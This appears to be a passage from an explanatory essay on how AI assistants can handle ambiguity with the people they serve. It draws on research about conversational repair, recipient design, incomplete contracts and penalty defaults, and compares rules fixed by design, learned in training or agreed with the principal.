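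In *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (2020), van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues compared two ways for simulated agents to deal with ambiguity. Some agents reasoned about each other, while others signalled trouble and resolved it together. The second method required less computation but made conversations longer, and how well it worked depended heavily on its details.

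However, one experiment suggests that people don't correct misunderstandings by simple rules. Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012), in *Recipient design in human communication*, analysed 23 pairs who played a game on a board of nine squares. In each round, one player, the sender, knew where both players' pieces should end up and which way they should point. The sender could communicate this only by moving their own piece, for up to five seconds. Most senders paused on the square where their partner's piece should go. To show which way it should point, many moved back and forth between that square and a neighbouring one.

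If senders followed a rule such as "if the partner chose the wrong square, pause longer next time", they should have paused longer after every error about the square. They did pause significantly longer when the partner had got only the square wrong. When the partner had got both the square and the direction wrong, the increase wasn't significant, and senders instead spent less time on the neighbouring square. This was a sensible correction, because the partner had often mistaken that square for the target. Blokpoel and colleagues conclude that senders had worked out why their partner misunderstood them.

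The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The relative length of the pause rose by a median of about 12% in the 37 cases where only the square was wrong and about 10% in the 41 cases where both were wrong. Only the first increase was significant, but the two are so similar that senders may have followed the simple rule in both cases. The change in time spent on the neighbouring square is better evidence, but it comes from only 25 cases.

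A more complicated set of rules could also reproduce the senders' behaviour. Blokpoel and colleagues reply that rules for every combination of cues would soon become unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no cues have about a million combinations. Since people evidently work out a partner's misunderstanding quickly, Blokpoel and colleagues think some feature of ordinary situations must make the task tractable, and that researchers still have to identify it.

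The simplest policy for an assistant is to say what it is unsure about and let the principal explain. The assistant doesn't need a theory of why the misunderstanding arose, but either it must notice that it is unsure or the principal must notice the mistake.

### Defaults that both sides know

Contracts leave gaps too, because nobody can list everything that might happen. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract. A worker who agrees to carry boxes across a room knows not to knock over a vase on the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and social norms supply the missing terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can fill gaps from the same sources.

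Contract law often fills a gap in a contract with the term that most people would have chosen. An assistant can find such a default by counting how many principals prefer each option. If 80% want old files archived and 20% want them deleted, it should archive them unless told otherwise. This takes far less computation than inferring each principal's wishes, although those in the minority have to say what they want.

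The best default is sometimes one the parties wouldn't want, because it encourages them to be explicit. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described these "penalty defaults" in 1989. If an American sales contract leaves out the price, a court can fill in a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, the court generally won't enforce it. An assistant could likewise choose a file name on its own but refuse to delete anything until the principal says which files. This works only if the principal knows what will happen if they say nothing.

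### Three meanings of "built in"

A rule can be built in in three ways: a developer fixes it in advance, the assistant learns it in training, or the assistant and the principal agree on it. The hardness results affect each case differently.

For rules fixed by design, the results are a problem if the developer wants a short list that fits one environment. They matter less for rules with a general proof, such as the rule of suggesting whatever is acceptable for the largest share of the remaining goals. That rule's bound on refusals holds for every folder tree, so nobody has to search for a new rule for each one. But the developer still has to check the proof's assumptions, for example that a wrong suggestion does no harm.

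The theorems apply most directly to learned rules, because training is a kind of adaptation. They rule out any fast training method that finds a good enough set of short rules whenever one exists. But a neural network doesn't have to use short rules, and its training data may be far from the worst case. Training can also do some of the assistant's work in advance, as it does for AssistanceZero. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* explores this idea with simulated speakers that practise on an internal model of a listener and, over time, need less reasoning to choose their words.

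The complexity results matter least for rules that an assistant and its principal agree on together. They need rules only for the requests this principal makes, and they can add an exception whenever something goes wrong. The list may get long, but a computer can easily follow a thousand exceptions. This approach doesn't suit actions such as deleting the only copy of a file, because the principal would add the exception only after losing the file.
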